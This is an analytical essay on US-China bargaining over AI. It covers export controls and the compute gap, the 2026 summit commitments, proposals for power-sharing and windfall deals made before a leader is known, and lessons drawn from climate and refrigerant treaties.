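The size of the American lead in AI depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, a dangerous field. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than a comparison of released models suggests.

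The gap in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American one's computing capacity. China has abundant energy, but its main chip designer, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The gap between the two countries' total compute may differ from the gap between these two sites, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites.

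Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which earlier export controls allowed. A new US rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

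The controls could improve American terms, as in the first bargaining example. If they lower China's fallback by 1 and cost the United States 0.5 in lost sales, the American share of a deal rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. That holds only if the deal would relax the controls, because otherwise China loses nothing extra by refusing. But relaxing them means giving China a source of power, so the United States has to consider what China would do with the chips. This may be one reason the dispute is so hard to settle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disagreements that remained after the November summit.

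American leverage could also decline. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. There is some evidence for this in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which reports the AI company DeepSeek's claim that Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and the data-centre comparison suggests that China is still very short of chips. American leverage will most likely grow for a year or so, as the new rule takes effect, and then decline as Huawei's production rises. The best evidence for the initial growth is Moonshot's forecast, though Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the effect of its rules.

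If this is right, the United States has reason to wait now and hurry later. It could easily miss the turning point, as American officials did in the 1940s.

### Winning first and regulating later

Some American officials go further and see the lead as a reason not to bargain over limits at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI talks, says the biggest risk AI poses to America is that China gets ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If that is true, a country should put off any rule that slows it down until it has won.

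The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes this position in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that it rests on three premises: that a technological lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the resulting lead makes a country safer.

Abiri disputes the premise that a lead lasts, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The three-month lag at the end of 2026 supports Abiri, since a lead that short hardly justifies giving up safeguards for years. A defender of racing could answer that three months might be enough if AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls away for good, and that the compute gap makes this more likely for the United States than for China. Nobody has observed such a breakaway. It would also be the kind of sudden shift that makes deals fail in Powell's model, so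 the more China believes a breakaway is coming, the harder China should try to prevent it.

Abiri rejects the link between deregulation and speed because clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. In Abiri's example, emissions standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD rather than destroying the car industry. This shows that regulation need not slow an industry over decades, but a particular rule, such as a mandatory delay before release, could still set a developer back in a race measured in months, so the case for racing is stronger on that timescale than Abiri allows.

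The safety argument applies whichever country is ahead. Abiri expects weak rules to give adversaries tools for information warfare in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and finally to put uncontrollable systems into use. Models from a country's own companies can cause all of these harms. Winning the race protects the country from Chinese dominance but not from accidents and misuse at home, so its government has to weigh these risks against each other.

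The promise to regulate later also has the flaw Powell describes. A rival knows the winner would have little reason to keep that promise, so the promise can't persuade the rival to slow down today.

A leader that doubts its lead will last might try to bargain with it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) study bargains in which a leader shares technology with a laggard and the laggard stops racing in return. They model these bargains on the nuclear order that the International Atomic Energy Agency helps to run, in which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. They find that such a bargain works only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from the race, so it has no reason to share technology to end it. When the two are almost level, the laggard has a good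 chance of winning and demands a lot in return for giving up. The knowledge it receives might then be enough to carry it past the leader if it broke its word.

The gap between the United States and China may be below this range if judged by released models, and above it if judged by compute. The export controls could therefore make a bargain more likely by widening a gap that is now too small, or less likely by leaving the United States so far ahead that it loses interest. A promise to share the proceeds of AI differs from a technology-sharing deal, and can be easier to make before anyone knows who will lead.

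### What the two governments agreed in 2026

China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the trade talks that preceded Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the visit, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. China's list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. Under the AI item, the governments would set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

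The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same wording on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and says the next exchange will take place "by" November rather than in November. Neither passage limits what a country may build or sets any penalties.

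The incident channel is the more concrete of the two commitments, but it is still only an outline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

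The outcome of the November summit is harder to establish, because the best-known agreement from it appears only in American accounts. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government's report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is a broader and less binding statement. The report presents this as something Xi said, and uses the word "agreed" only for a plan to map out future relations.

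The two accounts may describe the same conversation, with Bessent making more of it than Xinhua did. Even in Bessent's version, the agreement has no known content beyond the principle. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A commander is involved in the decision whether they approve a machine's list of targets in ten seconds or pick each target personally.

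### Who gains from waiting

In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. One would expect that reluctance from a government that thinks its position will improve with time, or at least that any limit would hurt it more than its rival.

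China publicly takes the opposite position. In October its top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A country that is behind in compute gains from rules that bind the leader, so the call is in China's interest whether or not it worries about the risks. Some analysts think China is also stalling. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from a Washington think tank, interprets Xi's diplomacy at the Beijing summit in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce, hold off new tariffs and export controls, and gain "more time and strategic space".

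Chinese commentators, however, say that Washington asked for AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They cite the AI partnerships that China made with 28 countries in July. If American officials believe that China is short of chips and Chinese officials believe that America is losing its lead, each government will expect better terms next year. Although they cannot both be right about who is gaining, both can hold out for those terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over arms control in the 1950s.

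All of this is inference from speeches and the timing of meetings. It is hard to tell whether a government is holding out for better terms or does not want a deal, as it was with American officials in the 1950s. The export rule is better evidence of American intentions than the speeches, because it costs American chip sellers money and the government let it take effect on the day of a summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count such curbs among the main threats to the détente.

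The September commitments could still matter for bargaining, even though they don't restrict anything. Officials who compare testing methods and report serious incidents will learn something about how capable the other country's systems are. If Debs and Monteiro are right that the danger comes from what a rival cannot see, even a little openness helps. But officials will also have a reason to withhold anything that would reveal a weakness or a lead.

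## Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

If American and Chinese officials exchange information about AI, they could also learn which country is ahead, and some agreements are possible only while nobody knows that.

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but once lightning has struck the house, no insurer will sell one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

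Forethought, a research organisation, gives an example in which one person will end up with 100 units of money and another with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Both value money at its square root, so every extra unit matters less than the one before. Without a deal, each can expect a value of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 62.5 for certain, which is worth 7.9. The deal removes the risk without changing how much money each gets on average. Once the outcome is known, the person with 100 would no longer agree to share.

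In the earlier example of A and B, not knowing who would have the better fallback changed how they split the gain from agreeing, but not the size of the gain. When the parties dislike risk, the gain is larger while they don't know who that will be.

### Choosing rules from an unknown position

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that uncertainty could help people with opposing interests agree on a constitution. People choosing a general rule often can't tell whether it will help or hurt them, so they have less reason to push for a version that favours their own group. The economics website Econlib gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on who pays for accidents. Hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or be the victim of one, so nearly everyone can accept rules that treat both fairly.

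The philosopher John Rawls asked people to judge principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own place in society. Buchanan relied instead on people's real uncertainty about their future position. His argument is therefore more useful for predicting what negotiators will do, but it fails when they can foresee that position. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book, leaves open whether people are uncertain enough in practice to agree unanimously.

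In *The politics of international regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1989) modeled how governments bargain over rules for natural resources and the environment. In his model, governments, like the citizens in Buchanan's, are unsure how the rules will affect them later, which makes it easier to find rules they can all accept.

*Magna Carta Club*, a blog post, contrasts Buchanan's view with a less flattering "political advantage lock-in theory", in which the people who write a constitution use it to preserve advantages they already have. The American states that Rui de Figueiredo studied fit this theory better than Buchanan's. Both theories could apply to AI. A government that is unsure whether it will lead has reason to protect whoever comes second, while one that is confident it will lead will write rules to suit the leader.

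### Two powers and one winner

Forethought's main example is set just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities advance very quickly. Unless the United States and China make a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country has an even chance of winning.

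Forethought assumes that both countries value resources by order of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of resources is then their base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit. The gamble, an even chance of either amount, has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

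Since each would accept anything above 100, it takes only 200 units to satisfy both, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If the leader's chance of winning is p, then:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus | Leader's share if they split the surplus equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
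| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 58% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 70% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | 82% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 96% |

Some deal is possible unless one country is certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as the odds do. The logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, so a country with probability p of winning prefers an even split to the gamble as long as 4p is below 3.7. Both countries accept an even split if each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

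That range is wide because a logarithmic scale weighs losing so heavily. If the countries valued resources by their square root instead, the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900, and an even split would be acceptable only if each country's chance of winning were between about 30% and 70%. If they valued every unit equally, there would be no surplus, since a coin toss for 10,000 would be as good as a guaranteed 5,000.

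### What waiting costs

Suppose the leader's chance is 80% today, and news next year will move it to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 now. It will be 9,353 if the chance falls to 70% and 6,016 if it rises to 90%, which averages 7,685. The average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus is concave in the leader's chance, so a move away from an even race lowers the surplus more than an equal move towards one raises it. Neither side can expect the news to move the leader's chance in a particular direction, because today's estimate would already reflect that expectation.

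The leader may still want to wait. If the two countries always split the surplus equally, the leader's share of the total rises from 58% now to an average of 61% next year. Forethought answers that the rival can offer the leader a better split today. If the rival offers 61% now, the leader is certain to get what it would get only on average by waiting, and both countries avoid a year of risk.

However, the falling surplus exaggerates the harm of waiting if the countries still make a deal next year. They will still have 10,000 units to divide, and they lose only certainty about the terms. In this example, that loss is equivalent to about 150 units between them, or 1.5% of the total. Waiting becomes very harmful if it continues until one country has won and no longer needs a deal. So Forethought is right that these deals have to come before the uncertainty ends, but a short delay that barely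 changes the odds would do little harm.

Forethought also thinks that power-sharing would be good for the world, because a single winner could impose its values on everyone, with no rival system to escape to. It presents the deals as hurting nobody else, but this is harder to accept for power-sharing, because other countries would have no say in how the United States and China divided the future.

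### Bets between individuals

Individuals can also trade on other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 if AI makes the world very rich and 10 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie is indifferent to it. If Bob promises Annie 30 in the rich world and she promises him 8 in the poor one, Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but on the logarithmic scale his gamble becomes as good as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6.

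People could also bet on moral questions. Someone who thinks resources would do far more good if a certain moral theory is true could agree to receive resources from others if it proves true and give them resources if it proves false. Forethought suggests that an AI system both sides trust could judge the bet, though they would first have to agree on which system to use and how to word the question.

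Contracts like these may not hold up in court. Most common-law systems will not let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, such as a payment a future government might make to every citizen. Bets are easier to enforce if people stake money they already have and leave it with a third party.

### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could insure each other and the public in a similar way. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate much of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. They wanted companies to sign before any had a serious prospect of such profits. The money would benefit people broadly, especially those AI had put out of work or otherwise harmed.

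The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a share of world output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. If it made $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe $488 billion.

The promise is cheap as long as that outcome is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and owing $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would cost the company about $649 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a 20% chance, it would cost about $13 billion. Signing early also makes the clause easier to defend in American courts, which judge a company's spending by what managers could expect at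 the time.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. They argue that a clause is easier to achieve, because it needs the consent of companies rather than political majorities, and that it could send money to people in other countries.

A Windfall Clause might also make the race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled companies that can gain speed by giving up safety. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster depends on its lead over the runner-up and on how much the companies want to avoid losing to each other. If the lead is 0.2 and the companies consider losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster, that chance is 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%.

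Now suppose both companies pledge to give half the winner's profits to good causes, and value each donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing the race matters less to them, so they take fewer risks, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 72%. If a safe win without a pledge is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, although it gives away half its profits, and the runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

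The result depends on companies caring a good deal about the causes they support. In the model's typical two-company race, companies that do not yet know who is ahead would pledge all their windfall profits only if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Many shareholders would probably value it at much less.

Bova and colleagues also find that companies can often agree on a clause more easily once they know who is ahead, which seems to contradict Forethought. By then they can see how large a pledge they need and avoid promising more. In the example, 65% of the winner's profits would be enough to make disaster impossible. Signing early is better mainly in the most dangerous races, with many competitors or strong rivalry.

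The two analyses disagree because they consider deals with different benefits. In Forethought's analysis, countries use a deal to insure themselves against losing, and a country that has already won no longer needs that insurance. In the other, companies are trying to avoid a disaster that would hurt the leader too, and that danger remains once they know who leads. Governments may therefore still be able to agree on AI safety when it is too late to agree on sharing power or wealth.

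No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. The nonprofit lost its claim to those profits when the company restructured in October 2025, according to a comparison by the campaign Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit instead has a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presents this as a way for the nonprofit to get major resources before AGI arrives. The change also reduces the public's claim on extreme profits.

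In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Like a Windfall Clause, the fund can grow with the company's success, but Anthropic will own it and the board can decline to add anything. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action taken now.

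### Whether the winner would keep its promise

An obvious objection to all these deals is that the winner will break them. Powell's commitment problem is at its worst here, because a country with a decisive advantage need not fear retaliation. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the analysis, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, points out that powerful parties have often broken their deals.

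The countries' dislike of risk gives the deal some protection. Suppose one of them has 5,000 units under the deal and could try to seize all 10,000, but would be left with 1 if it failed. On the logarithmic scale, it should try only if it is more than 92% sure of success. The deal can therefore hold even if cheating is possible, as long as the two countries can keep its success in doubt. This protection fails if one country has a decisive advantage, because that country will be sure of success.

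Forethought suggests preventing either country from getting that far ahead. The two could grow in step, with each watching the other and retaliating against small breaches. This works only if each can see what the other is capable of, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited missile defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable. Forethought admits that a country might be able to build the decisive technologies in secret.

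The countries could also have AI systems punish breaches, even by the government that installed them, or jointly build a force strong enough to restrain either country. Each would need to check that the other's system, or the joint force, would do as promised, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Some agreements made under uncertainty need less policing. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), which models the veil of uncertainty mathematically, shows that institutions can be self-enforcing when the benefit depends mostly on the weakest contributors. Disease control is a typical case, since a country with poor controls endangers itself as well as others. Agreements to prevent AI accidents may be partly self-enforcing for the same reason, but agreements to divide power are not, because one country can gain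 by taking the other's share.

A shorter deal requires less trust. The first agreement might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with new talks towards the end, much as the Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But whoever is stronger at renewal will get better terms, so both countries could start racing as the date approached, and the deal might collapse early. The countries would also lose much of their insurance against falling behind, since the new terms would reflect who had pulled ahead.

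### Disagreement about the odds

Forethought assumes that both countries agree on who is likely to win, but American and Chinese officials may not. If each country believes it has a 90% chance, each demands at least 3,981 units. The demands add up to 7,962, so a deal is still possible. If each believes it has a 95% chance, the demands add up to about 12,600, and no deal is possible. On the square-root scale, a deal becomes impossible once each country puts its own chance above about 70%.

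Governments may also dislike risk less than Forethought supposes. Bessent's warning about China winning the race implies that losing would be a catastrophe, and a country that believes this should value a guaranteed share highly. But a government that considers anything short of victory a catastrophe would see little difference between 5,000 units and 1, so it would rather gamble on winning.

### Signing before understanding

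Even a deal that both parties want and honour could be a mistake. Waiting has option value because people might learn a great deal during an intelligence explosion about what resources are worth and how they should use them. Someone might sell a claim to future wealth because they can't imagine needing it, then think of many uses for it. If AI has also made human labour nearly worthless, they could never earn that wealth back.

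Forethought worries about people who would later see that their reasoning was wrong at the time, whatever happened afterwards. This is different from regretting a fair bet that lost. A homeowner whose house never burns down has wasted money on insurance, but was still right to buy it. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

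Forethought's proposed safeguards include a test of whether people understand a deal before they enter it, and limits on how they may use what they win. It also suggests letting a court, or a future AI system chosen in advance, void a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. Courts already cancel contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but rarely because of poor judgement alone. A broader rule would protect more people, but it would also give every loser a reason to claim they had not understood the deal. In a power-sharing deal, the winning country would have that incentive, because it has to hand over part of what it won.

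A simpler option is a cap. Forethought suggests that individuals might commit no more than 10% of their future claims, so that even a terrible decision would leave them with most of what they had. Two countries could similarly agree that the winner will give the loser a tenth. At even odds, each would then face a gamble between 9,000 units and about 1,000, which on the logarithmic scale is as good as a guaranteed 3,000. The equivalent is 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split, so promising a tenth provides about three-fifths of the benefit of sharing equally, as it does on the square-root scale. The winner would also have less to gain by breaking its promise than under an even split.

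## What states do while an agreement is put off

When two governments expect to negotiate next year, what they build this year will affect the terms they get. Hoel found that one country's pollution cuts can lead others to pollute more even when nobody plans to negotiate. The prospect of talks gives each country further reasons to limit its own cuts.

The economists Beccherle and Tirole (2010) worked out those reasons in the case of climate policy in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*. They wrote a few months after the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 ended without binding limits on emissions, and worried about what governments would do while waiting another ten years for an agreement.

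### Acting alone, then negotiating

In their model, two regions, A and B, act alone in the first period. Each decides, for example, how strict to make its building standards or how much clean equipment to install. In the second period they negotiate pollution limits and a payment from one to the other. If the talks fail, each region pollutes as much as suits it. Early choices affect the second period because a region that has built coal plants finds it expensive to cut pollution later.

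Beccherle and Tirole assume that the talks end in Nash's solution, except that one region may be a tougher negotiator than the other. If s is the share of the gain that A can win, then:

A's total payoff = A's payoff today + A's breakdown payoff + s × (value of the deal − A's breakdown payoff − B's breakdown payoff)

Collecting the terms gives:

A's total payoff = A's payoff today + (1 − s) × A's breakdown payoff + s × (value of the deal − B's breakdown payoff)

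While a state waits for an agreement, it cares about the value of the deal, but it also wants to do well if the talks fail and wants the other state to do badly.

Beccherle and Tirole use the term "brinkmanship" for A's attempt to worsen B's position. If A builds coal plants today, it will pollute more after a breakdown, and B will make concessions in the talks to prevent that. The strength of this incentive equals s times the damage each unit of pollution does to B times the extra pollution A would emit if the talks failed. A tough negotiator whose partner suffers badly from pollution has the most to gain from brinkmanship.

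A weak negotiator also has reason to invest less in clean equipment. When s is small, A's payoff depends mostly on how well it would do without a deal. It would pollute more in that case than under an agreement, so clean equipment would be less useful to it. A therefore chooses its investment partly to suit a future without a deal, even if it is sure the talks will succeed. Beccherle and Tirole call this effort rebalancing.

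They also describe a way of raising the rival's costs, which works if each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the one before. Once A has committed to polluting heavily, each tonne B emits does B more harm than it otherwise would, so B would cut its pollution if talks broke down. A would benefit from those cuts without paying for them.

These incentives can trap both sides. Suppose a deal is worth 10, each country has a breakdown payoff of 3, and they split the gain from agreeing equally, so each gets 5. Before the talks, A can carry out a build-up that costs it 0.5, reduces the value of the deal by 0.4 and cuts B's breakdown payoff to 1. The gain from agreeing is then 9.6 − 3 − 1 = 5.6, so A gets 3 + 2.8 − 0.5 = 5.3 and B gets 1 + 2.8 = 3.8. B can do the same to A.

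| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3.8, B gets 5.3 |
| **A builds** | A gets 5.3, B gets 3.8 | A gets 4.1, B gets 4.1 |

Each country gains 0.3 by building, whatever the other does. If both build, the damage to their breakdown payoffs cancels out and neither gains leverage, but they have paid for the build-up and reduced the value of the deal. Each ends up 0.9 worse off than if neither had built.

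The two countries would therefore gain from agreeing not to build, even if they were not ready to agree on anything else. Beccherle and Tirole recommend a similar interim agreement on pollution. Governments can commit themselves to allowing pollution by selling companies permits for future years, since they will later hesitate to take away something companies have paid for. Beccherle and Tirole argue that if an ambitious treaty is out of reach, governments should at least agree to limit such permits.

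### When a late deal is worse than none

Beccherle and Tirole prove that delaying talks always leads to more pollution after the agreement than agreeing immediately would. A late deal may still be better than never negotiating. In one symmetric version of their model, regions choose the same early policies whether or not they expect talks, so the eventual deal reduces pollution.

Investment in clean technology can turn out differently. Suppose each region has an industry of size 1. Cleaning a fraction X of it early costs X²/6. Cleaning a fraction Y of the remaining plants later costs Y²/2 for each unit that remains. Every unit of pollution, wherever it comes from, does damage of 0.4 to each region. With these illustrative numbers, equally tough negotiators would behave as follows:

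| | Share of industry cleaned early | Share of the rest cleaned later | Pollution left, per region | Total cost to each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement from the start | 100% | – | 0 | 0.167 |
| No talks, ever | 96% | 40% | 0.024 | 0.176 |
| Talks in the second period | 84% | 80% | 0.032 | 0.194 |

Under the late agreement, each region cleans twice as large a share of its remaining plants, but four times as many plants remain. Pollution is higher than if the regions had never expected to negotiate, and both regions are worse off. This extreme result depends on early cleaning being cheap. If it cost a quarter more, each region would do slightly better with the late agreement than with none.

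Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds that short agreements can discourage investment in technology that cuts emissions. In the model, countries negotiate limits on emissions but leave investment in technology to each government, partly because countries can't easily check each other's research spending. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more. Countries that have invested little can hold out for generous limits. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Governments that foresee it invest less before each round of talks, and sometimes less than they would if they expected no agreement.

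Short agreements can leave all the countries worse off than if they had never negotiated. This is more likely when there are many countries and when the technology is expensive, long-lasting and easy for others to copy. The countries would do better to rule out short agreements before investing, but that promise is hard to keep because they all gain from negotiating once they have invested, whether their investments were good or bad.

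Harstad's remedy is a longer agreement. If a country knows its emissions limit for the next twenty years, it can invest without fear that success will lead to a tougher limit next year. Tight limits also push countries to invest, so an agreement that has to be short should require deeper cuts (Harstad 2012). In the Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties* (2015), Harstad suggests limits that last until all signatories agree to change them. Governments could still adjust the limits as they learned more, as they do when they renegotiate trade agreements that have no expiry date.

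Fearon's argument supports short agreements, since governments hold out longer over terms that will bind them longer. Harstad also sees a case for short agreements when only a few countries have joined, because a long one would fix the membership while it was still small. Countries thinking of staying out might then reconsider, knowing that a small group would choose a short agreement and that everyone would invest less as a result.

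### From Kyoto to Paris

Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, and warns that two are too few to test these theories properly.

However, governments have made the demands that the hold-up theory predicts. Harstad told the University of Oslo about European Union talks in which Poland, which had little renewable energy, argued that Denmark could cut its emissions more easily because it had invested so much in wind power. In October 2008, *The New York Times* reported similar arguments from countries seeking concessions. These reports show that early investment can weaken a country's case in the talks, but not that Denmark or any other country invested less because of it.

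A larger test came before the Copenhagen climate talks, when the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% from their 1990 level, and by 30% if others accepted a satisfactory agreement. According to Beccherle and Tirole, some observers thought the EU had weakened its position by conceding early, while others saw a way to show good faith and get serious negotiations started. By February 2010, only three of 39 developed countries (Russia, Croatia and Belarus) had raised their earlier targets, and Canada had lowered its own, according to the advocacy group Third World Network. Most of the pledges were conditional on what other countries did. Nobody knows whether they would have been even weaker without the European offer.

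The Copenhagen Accord also let countries choose what to measure their cuts against. Each developed country picked its own base year, and some developing countries promised cuts from a forecast of what they would otherwise emit (McKibbin, Morris and Wilcoxen 2016). If a country promises to emit 20% less than forecast, it can emit 80 units under a forecast of 100, or 100 units under a forecast of 125. This gave governments an incentive to forecast high emissions, though that alone does not prove that any of them exaggerated.

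There is more direct evidence about companies. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024), in *Financing and the Green Paradox*, studied how companies behaved around the Paris Agreement and the Waxman-Markey bill, an American emissions trading plan that the House of Representatives passed in 2009. Companies exposed to climate rules increased their investment beforehand, and after Paris their emissions rose. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest this happened because polluting companies expected future rules to make borrowing more expensive. The study supports the idea that people build before a limit arrives, but it offers little evidence about building to gain leverage over another government.

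Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together over time. This contradicts the theory, because one would expect the opposite if countries mainly exploited one another's restraint. Melnick attributes the pattern to countries learning from one another whether a green transition works and pays. Countries could also be responding to the same events, such as a fall in the price of solar panels.

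Waiting also helped governments move from Kyoto to terms that nearly every country would accept in Paris, but the terms were weaker. Kyoto set binding limits for 37 countries, while Paris lets each government decide its own contribution. Harstad explains the change using w, the weight each country's contribution gives to the others' interests. In the model, a country will stay in an agreement only if it has at most 1 + 2/w members, so the limit is three members if w is 1 and 21 if w is 0.1. By 2015 there were more large emitters to bring in, so an agreement that required less of each had become more attractive.

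### Baselines that reward building

A treaty that bases each party's allowance on what it has in some future year gives them all a reason to have more by then. In October 2016, governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. China had to freeze its use in 2024 at a baseline that depended on its use from 2020 to 2022, which gave it a reason to use more in those years.

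Chinese producers had more than three years' notice. Some sped up construction so that their plants would be running before the baseline period and they could compete for larger quotas, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). The trade magazine listed new capacity of 80,000 tonnes a year for one common refrigerant, 60,000 for a second and 30,000 for a third. The companies knew quotas could be valuable because they had seen prices rise when quotas restricted an earlier generation of refrigerants.

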